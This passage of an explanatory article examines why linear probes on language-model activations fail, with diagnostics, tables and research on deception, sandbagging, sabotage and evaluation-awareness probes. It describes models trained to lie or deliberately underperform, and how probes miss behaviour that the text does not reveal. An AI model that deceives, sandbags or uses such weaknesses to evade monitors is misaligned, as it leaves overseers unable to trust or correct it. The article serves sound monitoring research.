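# Reading a language model's internal states when linear probes fail

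## What a linear probe reads and what counts as failure

A linear probe is a simple classifier that estimates a property of a language model's internal state from the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The property can be grammatical, such as whether a word is a verb, or relevant to safety, such as whether the model's answer is a lie. In language research, probing began with grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that probing was most popular between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tried to recover syntactic categories, semantic roles and sentence lengths from models' internal states. By 2021, the method's limits were clear enough to be the subject of a review, *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021).

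Much of the current interest in probes is in monitoring, because a developer who could detect deception from a model's internal states would not have to trust what the model says. But probes often fail, and a low score is easy to misread. It may mean that the model does not contain the information, that the probe could not extract it, or that the test was flawed. Telling these apart requires knowing what a probe takes as input and how researchers score it.

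### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is typically several thousand entries long. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that turns up throughout this literature, has 80 of them. If h(t, l) is the vector for token t after layer l, then, as Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, set it out, each layer performs the update

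h(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + attention + MLP

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it. The MLP term comes from a small neural network that works on each token separately. Each layer takes a running total, called the residual stream, as input and adds to it. An activation is the residual stream's vector at one layer for one token. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, which determines what it writes next.

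The activation for a late token can carry information about everything before it, but none about what follows. A 500-token reply in an 80-layer model yields 40,000 activations, and a typical probe reads a small fraction of them.

### From activation to score

A linear probe multiplies each entry of the activation h by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as a probability. The probe learns only the weights w and the constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score depends only on how far h lies along it. The usual way to find w is logistic regression, which adjusts w and b until p is high for the positive examples and low for the negative ones. A penalty on large weights helps keep the probe from fitting chance patterns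 in the data.

The difference-of-means probe is even simpler and needs no fitting. Its direction is the average activation of the positive examples minus the average activation of the negative examples, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Bajwa and Poesio (2026) note in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* that this works well for matched pairs of examples because the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share.

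The formula leaves four things for the researcher to settle, and a problem with any of them can make a probe fail. One is the labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as strategic deception. A model that plays a deceptive character on request may be trying to create a false belief or may just be following instructions, so a probe that disagrees with the label may be right.

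The researcher must also pick a layer and a token position, and the best choice varies with the property. On Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, Bajwa and Poesio read deception best at layer 12, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) at layer 19, and the stakes of a conversation at layer 20. Their sycophantic and candid replies followed one template and differed mainly in the closing words, so probes on the last token worked best. Averaging over all tokens worked best for stakes, which depend on the whole text.

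The training data may matter most. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 deception probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, using examples that instruct the model to be honest or dishonest. The wording of those instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in the probes' performance. The choice of layer explained 2.7%, though they tried only three layers, and the choice of tokens explained 0.6%.

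### Ranking, thresholds and unfamiliar data

The standard measure is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Below 0.5, the probe ranks examples in reverse, which is still informative because reversing the sign of the scores turns an AUROC of 0.1 into 0.9.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a working monitor needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. Once the threshold is fixed, researchers can also measure accuracy, the false positive rate and recall. Accuracy is the share of all examples that the probe classifies correctly. The false positive rate is the share of negatives that it flags, and recall, or the detection rate, is the share of positives that it flags. Because most of what a model does is harmless, researchers often set the threshold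 so that the probe flags 1% of negatives, and then measure recall.

A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch no deception at a low false positive rate. Suppose a probe scores 1,000 honest transcripts and 100 deceptive ones, and 20 of the honest transcripts score above every deceptive one while the other 980 score below every deceptive one. The AUROC is 0.98, but a threshold that flags only 1% of the honest transcripts flags just the ten highest-scoring transcripts, all of them honest. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe catches every deceptive transcript.

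The source of the test examples matters just as much. Held-out examples from the training dataset share its format, topics and quirks, while out-of-distribution (OOD) testing uses a different kind of data. For example, in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained their probes on short messages that GPT-4o had written and tested them on data that included medical records and mental-health conversations. A change in length alone can also make test data OOD. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long contexts and conversations of many turns.

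### A probe that worked

Much later work compares its results with those of *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The paper's training data is very simple. In each pair, the same true statement, such as a fact about the blue whale, appears twice as the model's response. One copy follows the instruction "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other follows the same instruction with "a dishonest person". The probe uses only activations from the statement, leaving out the last five tokens so that the sentence could still end truthfully or falsely. Because these words are identical in both copies, any difference in their activations must come from the instruction.

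The researchers then applied the probe to situations that look nothing like this. In one, the model conceals insider trading. In another, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a safety test. Each of the 371 scenarios in a role-playing set gives the model a character with a reason to lie and pairs an honest answer with a deceptive one. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) cites AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 for the original probe. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues rebuilt the probe with logistic regression on layer 22 of Llama 3.3 70B (*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, 2026). Their version had an AUROC of 0.963 on the role-playing set and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a 1% false positive rate, in line with the original.

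The probe transferred successfully, but there are two reasons to be cautious about its detection rate. Casademunt and colleagues set the threshold on 1,000 ordinary requests unrelated to deception, so the false alarm rate could be higher for honest answers in situations that invite deception. Deception may also be rare. If 100 replies in 100,000 are deceptive, a probe with these rates would catch about 87 of them and raise 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be correct.

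More recent work has applied probes in harder settings. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on about 163,000 transcripts and used them to detect sabotage by coding agents. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 on one benchmark, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions as text.

### Present, extractable, used

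A probe's score can be evidence for three claims, which people often confuse. The first is that the activation contains the information, meaning that some calculation, however elaborate, would recover it. The second is that a particular method, trained on particular data, can extract it. The third is that the model uses the information, so that changing it would change the model's output.

Presence is a cheap property. An activation that preserves the wording of the prompt contains, in this sense, everything that follows from the wording. It is also compatible with a dreadful probe score. Jayabahu built a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, and the model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. One version of Gemma 2 9B learned through rewards to lie to the rival every time. A truth probe trained only on conversations with allies scored an AUROC of 0.006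 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. It would be natural to conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. Yet another linear probe, trained on both kinds of conversation, scored 1.000 on the same activations. (It may simply be reading a retained copy of the prompt, as Jayabahu acknowledges, so the result shows nothing about use.)

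Showing that a model uses the information a probe reads requires an intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports one involving a true/false probe for Gemma 2 9B. The experimenters split the model's activations into component features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that affected both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting an equal number that affected only the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. So a probe can depend heavily on information that the model barely uses.

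Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, found a similar gap between reading a property and using it to change behaviour. Their difference-of-means probe distinguished test prompts from real use with an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction and 0.584 for prompt length alone. In a model instructed to underperform, adding directions from such probes to the activations recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a line to the prompt recovered 83%. The good AUROC alone doesn't show whether the model uses the information. The small steering effect doesn't settle this either, because the direction that reads a property best is often a poor one for changing behaviour.

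If a probe scores well on a fair test, the information can be extracted from the model's internal states and so must be present in them. A low score is only weak evidence that the information is absent, because a different probe or different training data might have extracted it.

### Three different failures

The simplest kind of failure is a low score on held-out examples from the probe's own dataset. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), probes had to predict, before a model began its answer, whether it would succeed. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, a linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.64, while a small neural network reached 0.76. A low score like this could mean that a weighted sum is too simple, or that the probe was reading the wrong layer or token.

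When linear probes for deception fail, the cause is seldom that no direction separates the classes. Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on each of ten deception datasets, and nine scored at least 0.993 on held-out examples. The probe trained on the standard honest and dishonest instructions averaged only 0.689 over the same ten datasets, and scored 0.374 on one of them. Each dataset has a direction that separates the classes, but this probe failed out of distribution because it had learned a different direction from its training data.

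Wang and colleagues report a more severe failure in classifiers of harmful prompts. One classifier, on Gemma 3 27B, was 99.4% accurate on data like its training data, but flagged none of the prompts in one unfamiliar set and 1.2% in another. Both sets contain only harmful prompts, so these figures are detection rates at the original threshold. They don't show whether the classifier had stopped ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones or still ranked them correctly but scored most harmful prompts below the threshold. A new threshold would fix only the second problem.

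A probe can also score well by using the wrong cue, and the score alone does not reveal this. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) rebuilt a Goldowsky-Dill probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested it on true answers from the ordinary assistant and false ones from personas such as a flat-earther. Its AUROC was 0.862. But every false answer came with a persona prompt and every true one with a neutral prompt, so the probe could score well just by recognising the prompt. When both answers were placed under the same persona prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438. In a further test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The AUROC was then 0.170, apparently because the probe was tracking compliance with instructions more than truth. The original 0.862 came from data quite unlike the training pairs, which shows that an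 OOD test does not expose a wrong cue when that cue is correlated with the label in the test data.

In practice, an investigator may not know which of these failures has occurred. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes an exercise in which one team had to identify which models another team had trained to underperform. Probes built from honest and dishonest instructions gave clearly raised scores on one model trained this way, Cedar, but not on another, Oak, and the investigators remained largely unsure whether their probes had detected the right thing.

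### Why linear probes come first, and what else there is

Linear probes remain the usual starting point, largely because they cost so little. The model under watch computes its activations anyway, and McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes match medium-sized language-model monitors at about a millionth of the computation. (They are not equal to the best ones: at a 1% false positive rate their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor 55%.)

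Having few parameters also makes a linear probe's results easier to interpret. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) explains that a larger probe needs more data and may learn the task itself, in which case its success reflects what the probe learned as much as what the activation contains.

The hypothesis that models store concepts as directions is also a theoretical reason to use linear probes. Each layer reads the residual stream through matrix multiplications, so later layers and probes can easily pick up information that lies along a direction. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) observes that linear readouts succeed in surprisingly many settings and proposes an explanation based on the architecture. But the hypothesis has known exceptions. Nguyen and colleagues cite earlier findings that some features do not fit on a single line.

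When a linear probe fails, the alternatives change different parts of its method. Non-linear probes replace the weighted sum with a small neural network, and attention probes learn which tokens of a text to weight. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A lens maps an activation to words in the model's vocabulary. Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about activations. A natural language autoencoder pairs a model that describes an activation in text with one that rebuilds the activation from the description.

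| Reader | Input | Labels needed | Output | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One activation, or an average of several | Examples labelled for the property | A score | One weighted sum per activation |
| Non-linear probe | One activation | Examples labelled for the property, usually more of them | A score | A small neural network per activation |
| Attention probe | Activations from all tokens of a text | One label per text | A score | Slightly more than a linear probe on every token |
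| Sparse autoencoder | One activation | None for training; some labels or descriptions to interpret the directions | A short list of active directions and their strengths | Heavy training once per layer, then cheap |
| Lens | One activation | None | Scores over the vocabulary | About one large matrix multiplication; some versions need fitting first |
| Activation oracle | One or more activations and a question | Question-and-answer training data, but none for each new property | An answer in plain language | Training a language model, then running it for every question |
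| Natural language autoencoder | One activation | None; the training target is the activation itself | A description in plain language | Training two language models, then generating text for every activation |

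## Finding out why a linear probe failed

A low probe score has seven likely causes: wrong labels, the wrong layer or token, too little data, a cue in the text that stands in for the behaviour, a shift between training and test data, information stored non-linearly, and information that is absent. It makes sense to check them in roughly that order, because the early checks take little effort and catch faults that would also spoil a more complex reader trained on the same examples. Absence comes last because no single test can establish it.

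### Labels

A probe learns to predict what its labels record, which may not be the property the researcher has in mind. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, point out that a widely used set of scientific statements includes the claim that humans have five senses, which is not clearly true. If enough labels follow popular opinion instead of fact, a probe that tracks opinion will score better than one that tracks truth.

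Deception is harder to label than truth, because a model can deceive without saying anything false. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) tested three open models and found that some reliably misled with statements that were not false. A truth probe is correct not to flag such a statement, but it will appear to have failed if the statement was labelled deceptive.

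Labeling an answer a lie also assumes that the model knows the truth. Von Klinski and colleagues checked this by asking the ordinary assistant, which had no reason to lie, each question five times and discarding the questions it got wrong. For *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden trait. Here the trait was a belief that the model contradicts in its answers, and Cooney used the model's written reasoning to verify that it held the belief.

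The simplest test is to read the examples that the probe gets most confidently wrong. If a second annotator who has not seen the scores often gives these examples the same labels as the probe, the original labels need fixing first.

### Layer and token

A probe can fail in the same way whether the code extracts activations from the wrong place or the layer is badly chosen. So it helps to start by probing for a property that the activations must encode, such as the language of the prompt. If that probe also fails, the code is probably wrong.

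Researchers usually pick token positions by habit. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) groups these choices into three types: a fixed position such as the last token of the input, a position tied to the signal such as the last token of a person's name, and a combination of many positions. Each is a guess about where a property is readable, and can be wrong. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the example "Boston is in the US." Probing the full stop assumes that the model's judgement of the claim is still represented at the end of the sentence. The paper proposes reading the activation just after "in the" instead, where the model is about to supply the fact. It is unclear how much this matters, since Levinstein and Herrmann found little difference between probing the full stop and probing the token before it.

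An investigator can find out whether a probe failed because of its layer or position by training the same probe at many layers and positions and comparing the results on held-out data. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) did this with probes for a model's preferences between tasks. On Gemma 3 27B, probes at three positions around the boundary between the user's message and the reply had correlations with the true values within 0.01 of one another. Averaging over the tokens of the task did noticeably worse. An investigator who sees such similar results at nearby positions doesn't need to find the exact token.

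In other cases, probing a single token position is not enough. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used probes to predict the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A linear probe at its best layer was right 31.85% of the time, while an attention probe reached 87.98%. The same attention design trained on random labels reached 28.24%, so the linear probe had found almost nothing. The linear probe's accuracy rose slightly above chance only in the later layers and towards the end of the text, which suggests that the answer is readable only at some tokens. Someone who had tried only the linear probe could easily have concluded that the answer was stored non-linearly or that the model had not yet settled on one.

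Averaging across tokens includes some that carry no signal. Bajwa and Poesio found that 53% of the tokens in their high-stakes training examples were formatting markers, identical in both classes, so they removed these markers from the average.

The data used to pick the layer also matters. For each probe, von Klinski and colleagues chose the earliest layer with the highest AUROC on held-out examples from its training set. This gave a layer near the middle of the model for most probes, but layer 4 of 80 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, probably because the instruction to be honest or dishonest is easy to read that early and the held-out examples contain the same instruction. When the researchers chose again using a separate role-playing dataset, they got layer 22. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) avoids the problem by ranking layers by their average AUROC across different domains,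 which gave layer 33 of the same model. With either method, the final score has to come from fresh data, because the best of 80 layers will look good partly by luck.

### Amount of data

A linear probe has several thousand weights, so it can usually fit a training set of only a few hundred examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. A perfect training score on so few examples is therefore not evidence that the probe has found anything meaningful in the model's internal states.

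Two quick checks help here. One is to shuffle the labels and retrain. If the real labels give no better held-out score than the shuffled ones, the probe has found no signal. The other is to plot a learning curve by training on 100, 200, and then 400 examples and measuring the held-out score each time. If the score is still rising at the end, it is worth collecting more data. If it leveled off early, more examples of the same kind are unlikely to help.

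The amount of training data needed depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small neural networks to detect lies, using between 100 and 3,000 transcripts from each of four language models. Extra transcripts and larger networks brought modest gains. Larger networks still helped with kinds of lies that were missing from the training data, but access to more of the model's layers did not always help.

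A probe trained on a large dataset can still fail if the data is bad. The largest training set in von Klinski and colleagues' comparison had 129,776 responses, but the probe trained on it had an AUROC of 0.032 on the formatting test, where truth and compliance conflict. More data of that kind would only have made the probe's errors more consistent.

### A cue in the text

A probe that fails this badly has usually learned to detect something that accompanied the behaviour in its training data. Often it has learned to detect explicit text about the behaviour, such as a system prompt telling the model to underperform or a statement in the model's written reasoning that it is doing so.

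*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* measured how much probes depend on text that reveals the behaviour they are meant to detect, testing sandbagging, sycophancy and bias. When the researchers filtered out the revealing tokens, AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.38, depending on the setting. They also trained model organisms that show a behaviour without putting it into words. On these, the probes scored 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered test, and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.89. The organisms may differ from the original setups in other ways, so the missing text may not account for the whole gap. But the sandbagging score is close to chance, and a monitor that reads the model's output could have found the revealing sentences without access to activations. The reason to use a probe is to detect behaviour that the text doesn't reveal.

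Filtering out the activations for the system prompt is also a weaker test than it looks, because attention has already copied information from the system prompt into the activations for later tokens. A stricter test keeps the text around the behaviour the same in both classes.

*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, shows that a detector can learn which model wrote a text instead of whether the text is deceptive. Their detectors used embeddings, which are vectors that summarise a piece of text, rather than the suspect model's activations, but a probe on activations can fail in the same way. The detectors caught 89% of sandbagging when the deceptive and honest texts came from a mixture of models, but only 2% when one model had written both. The researchers confirmed that the detectors had learned to recognise the author by giving them honest text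 from two different models, which they separated with high accuracy. The same check works for any suspected cue, by testing whether the probe still separates two classes when neither contains the behaviour and only one contains the cue.

Another approach is to test the probe on data where the cue and the label disagree. Von Klinski and colleagues built three datasets in which something that usually accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead. In one, earlier worked examples and a scoring rule reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The third is the formatting test, on which every earlier probe had an AUROC below 0.4, except one whose scores tended to be reversed anyway.

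They then fixed the fault with a new linear probe, trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. A third of the training examples include an instruction to give the wrong answer, but the labels still follow the truth, so a probe that tracks obedience or probability gets those examples wrong. On Llama 3.3 70B the new probe scored 1.000 on all three tests, as expected, since the training data broke exactly those links. The better evidence is its score of 0.976 on true and false answers placed under the same persona prompt, where the Goldowsky-Dill probe had scored below chance. Since both probes are linear, the earlier probe's failure was not due to linearity.

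Passing such tests does not prove that a probe is free of confounds. On Gemma 4 31B, an earlier detector that reads the model's activations at its answer to "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on all three tests but scored 0.171 under the shared persona prompt. It was presumably following a cue that nobody has yet identified.

### Negation, typos and the limits of truth probes

When a probe does well on data like its training data and badly elsewhere, either its direction doesn't carry over to the new data but another direction would work there, or the classes no longer separate in the new data's activations. To tell which, an investigator can train a second probe on the new data and score it on held-out examples from the same source. Both kinds of failure have occurred in work on truth probes.

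Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt an earlier truth detector on Meta's older LLaMA 30B model. The detector is a four-layer neural network, so linearity cannot explain its failures. They trained it on statements about animals, cities, companies and similar topics. On scientific facts, which were not in its training data, it was 81% to 83% accurate, depending on which LLaMA layer it read. The researchers then negated some of these facts, producing sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, but accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A probe that classified the underlying claim without accounting for the "not" would make such errors. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

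They also tested a method that needs no labels, contrast-consistent search. It takes pairs consisting of a statement x⁺ and its negation x⁻, and trains a probe p to minimise

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one of the statements is true. The second is small when either probability is near 0, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. But a probe can make both terms zero without detecting truth, by outputting 1 for every sentence without a negation and 0 for every sentence with one. The trained probe did roughly this at the last layer, where its average output was 0.968 for plain sentences and 0.035 for negated ones. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, even though the researchers had applied the standard normalisation that should hide which sentence contains the "not".

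These results left open whether the model's activations fail to distinguish true negated statements from false ones, or whether the probes had learned the wrong thing. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) addressed this by training new probes on the altered statements as well as testing on them. A non-linear probe retrained on negated statements did about as well as on the original statements, so the earlier probes had failed because they learned the wrong thing.

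Other alterations did lasting damage. The researchers added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual each version was by its perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. They compared a linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True), a method that prompts the model to say whether a statement is true and uses the probabilities of the two answers. On simple statements with Llama 3.1 8B, all three began with an AUROC of at least 0.96 and got worse as perplexity rose. The standardised slopes were −0.43 for the linear probe, −0.46 for the non-linear one and −0.64 for P(True). Translation was an exception, because it barely changed perplexity but did more harm than the other changes.

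The non-linear probe was no more robust than the linear one here, which suggests that the activations had become harder to separate. A typo or an odd word order could instead have moved the signal away from the last token, the only one the probes read. That seems less likely, because P(True) lets the model use the whole statement and still declined faster than either probe. A developer who wants to monitor messy text should train the probe on messy text, but shouldn't expect this to recover all of the lost performance.

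### Non-linear storage and the Othello case

To test whether a model stores information non-linearly, researchers usually train a linear and a non-linear probe on the same activations and compare them. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, using relations such as "above" and "left of" in a small Llama model. The linear probes were nearly perfect and the non-linear ones did no better, so the researchers concluded that the model stores these relations linearly. The result is harder to interpret when the non-linear probe does much better, and the best-known example of this misled researchers.

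In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small transformer with eight layers and 512-entry activations, on the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move turns over the opposing discs it traps. The training data was 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. It included neither the board nor the rules, yet the model's top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

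To test whether the model kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer. On an untrained network with random weights, the best linear probe misclassified 26.7%, so training had made little difference to what a linear probe could find. A probe with one hidden layer brought the error on the trained model down to 1.7%. On the untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe, so it was not simply computing the board from a record of the moves.

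The researchers also showed that the model used the information the non-linear probe read. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different colour, and the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board. This was strong evidence that the model represented the board internally. It also seemed to show that the representation had no simple linear form.

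Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, suspected that the probe was doing some of the computation itself. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes spending about 20 hours looking at individual neurons. Some fired on every other move. One responded to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 when the move number was odd, and to the opposite colours when it was even. This is because the model predicts moves for both players. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, so the model represents the board in those terms.

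Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" and trained linear probes again. These are the lowest error rates at any layer in the two papers:

| Probe | Labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
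| Non-linear | Black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | Not tested | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe did better than the non-linear probe had done with the old ones. A little algebra explains why. For an occupied square, let r be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then the colour of the disc, with +1 for black, is

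c = s × r

On black's turns r equals c, and on white's turns r equals −c. Across a whole game the two cases cancel, so r on its own gives no clue to the colour. Giving the probe s as well does not help, because a weighted sum of s and r cannot reproduce their product. A network with a hidden layer can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that the original non-linear probe did exactly this. (The linear probe could still tell empty squares from occupied ones, which helps to explain why its error was not higher.)

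Adding the new "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations also made the model predict moves as if a disc had been flipped. Its predictions then contained an average of 0.10 errors, measured against the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 0.12 for the older, more complicated method and 2.72 with no edit.

According to Nanda, the outcome was uncertain beforehand. Chris Olah, a founder of this style of research, had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

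When a non-linear probe beats a linear one by a wide margin, the label may be combining two things that the model stores separately. Nanda checked for this by training a linear probe on odd moves only. The probe was nearly perfect on those moves, and it worked reasonably well on even moves once he reversed its output. An investigator can easily run the same check in other settings by splitting the data on whatever might correspond to the turn, such as who is speaking or whom the model is addressing, and training a linear probe on each part. If each probe succeeds but their signs disagree, the labels are at fault. If the separate probes also fail, non-linear storage becomes a serious possibility, and there are known cases of it.

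### Absent information

If the labels are correct, a sweep finds nothing, and a non-linear probe trained on plenty of the target data does no better than one trained on shuffled labels, the information may be absent from the activations that the probes read. It could still be elsewhere in the model.

The model's behaviour is the best guide to why a probe failed. If two prompts differ only in the property of interest and the model reliably responds to them differently, some activation must carry the difference, because the model computes its output only from its activations. The next step is then to probe other layers and tokens. The probe may also have been applied too early, since a probe on the prompt cannot read a choice that the model makes only halfway through its reply.

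Cooney's results show that it is risky to infer from a failed probe that a model lacks a belief. When prompts told models to lie, all four detectors in the study worked better on more capable models, across 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. On the 13 models trained to lie, both activation probes did much worse, as did a classifier based on the probabilities of the model's answers. But a language model that read the trained models' written reasoning kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers). Cooney acknowledges that this figure is inflated, because the study selected models whose beliefs were legible in their reasoning, but it still shows that the beliefs could be detected when the probes missed them.

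Failed probes alone don't make a convincing case that a model doesn't represent a property. If the model also can't answer a direct question about the property, even under conditions that strongly favour answering, and its behaviour doesn't change with the property, then absence is a better explanation than every probe having missed it.

### From symptom to next step

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
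|---|---|---|
| The probe cannot read even an obvious property, such as the prompt's language | A bug in extracting activations | Check which layer and tokens the code reads |
| A second annotator often sides with the probe on its confident errors | Wrong labels | Relabel, and drop questions that the model cannot answer |
| The score changes sharply between layers or tokens | Wrong layer or token | Choose the position on separate validation data, or try a probe that reads many tokens |
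| The training score is high, the held-out score is low, and the held-out score rises with each batch of examples | Too little data | Collect more examples, or penalise large weights more heavily |
| The score collapses when both classes share the same prompt or author | A cue in the text | Add training examples in which the cue and the label disagree |
| AUROC is far below 0.5 on new data | A cue that goes with the opposite label there | Find the cue; reversing the scores will fail on the next dataset |
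| AUROC is good on new data but the probe catches few cases | A shift in the scores | Set a new threshold on data from the new source |
| The probe fails on new data, but a probe trained on that data succeeds | A shift between training and test data | Train on a wider mix of sources |
| A non-linear probe far outperforms a linear one on the same activations | Labels that combine two variables, or non-linear storage | Split the data by the suspected second variable and retrain linear probes on each part |
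| No probe trained on the target data beats shuffled labels | Information absent from those activations | Test whether the model's behaviour depends on the property; if it does, search other layers and tokens |

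## Non-linear probes on a single activation

A linear probe fails when no weighted sum of an activation's entries separates the two classes. A non-linear probe may still succeed on the same activations because it can combine entries before weighting them, for instance by multiplying two of them. Researchers have argued since at least 2019 about what its success proves about the model.

### Four clusters that defeat a weighted sum

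Suppose an activation has only two entries, x₁ and x₂, and the examples form four tight clusters of equal size at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). An example is positive if its entries have the same sign and negative if their signs differ, so the label is the sign of x₁ × x₂. This is the exclusive-or (XOR) problem, and neither entry alone predicts the label better than chance.

The two positive clusters lie opposite each other and average to (0, 0), and so do the two negative clusters. The difference between the class means is therefore zero, so a difference-of-means probe has no direction.

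Logistic regression also learns zero weights and outputs 0.5 for every example. The gradient of its loss with respect to the weights is the sum of (p − y)h over all examples, where p is the probe's output and y is 1 for positives and 0 for negatives. When the weights and the constant are zero, p is 0.5 everywhere, so the gradient is half the sum of the negative activations minus half the sum of the positive ones. Both sums are zero. The gradient for the constant is also zero, because the classes are equally large. Since the loss is convex, zero weights and a zero constant minimize it.

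Other directions don't rank the classes any better. The scores of both classes are symmetric around zero in every direction, so the AUROC is always exactly 0.5. A linear probe can still be 75% accurate without having found the combination. For example, a probe that flags every example with x₁ + x₂ above 1 catches the cluster at (1, 1), misses the one at (−1, −1) and is right about the other two.

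Adding a third entry, x₁ × x₂, solves the problem. It is 1 for every positive example and −1 for every negative one, so a linear probe can use it to classify every example correctly. The colour of a disc in Othello-GPT has the same structure. It is the product of whose turn it is and whether the disc belongs to the player to move, with each coded as 1 or −1.

### Combinations and circles in real models

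Linear probes can often read combinations like the one in this example, because language models often store the combination along a direction of its own. Samuel Marks set out to refute this idea but ended up confirming it in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* (2024). Marks took statements about which country a city is in, half of them negated, and put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each. The label was whether exactly one of two things was true: the speaker was Alice, or the statement contained "not". A model has no obvious use for this label, yet linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B read it almost perfectly. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, the probes no longer beat the 75% accuracy that a linear probe can reach without the combination.

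This does not happen in every model. A researcher commenting on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* tried a similar test on another model. They read both variables with at least 90% accuracy but their combination with at most 75%, and marked the result as low-confidence. Othello-GPT is a clearer exception, since linear probes failed to read the colour of its discs.

One explanation offered in that discussion is interference. If a model computes one feature slightly differently when another is present, a probe can detect the combination of the two from that difference, even though the combination is only a side effect. This signal should be weak, and it was in Marks's data. The first principal component of the activations reflected the presence of "not", while the combination became visible only from about the sixth component on.

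The faintness matters for ordinary linear probes too. Let a be the property of interest and b some unrelated property, each either 1 or −1. Suppose the model stores a along one direction and k × a × b along another, where k is the strength of the combination. If b is always −1 in the training data, a difference-of-means probe uses both directions, and its score is proportional to

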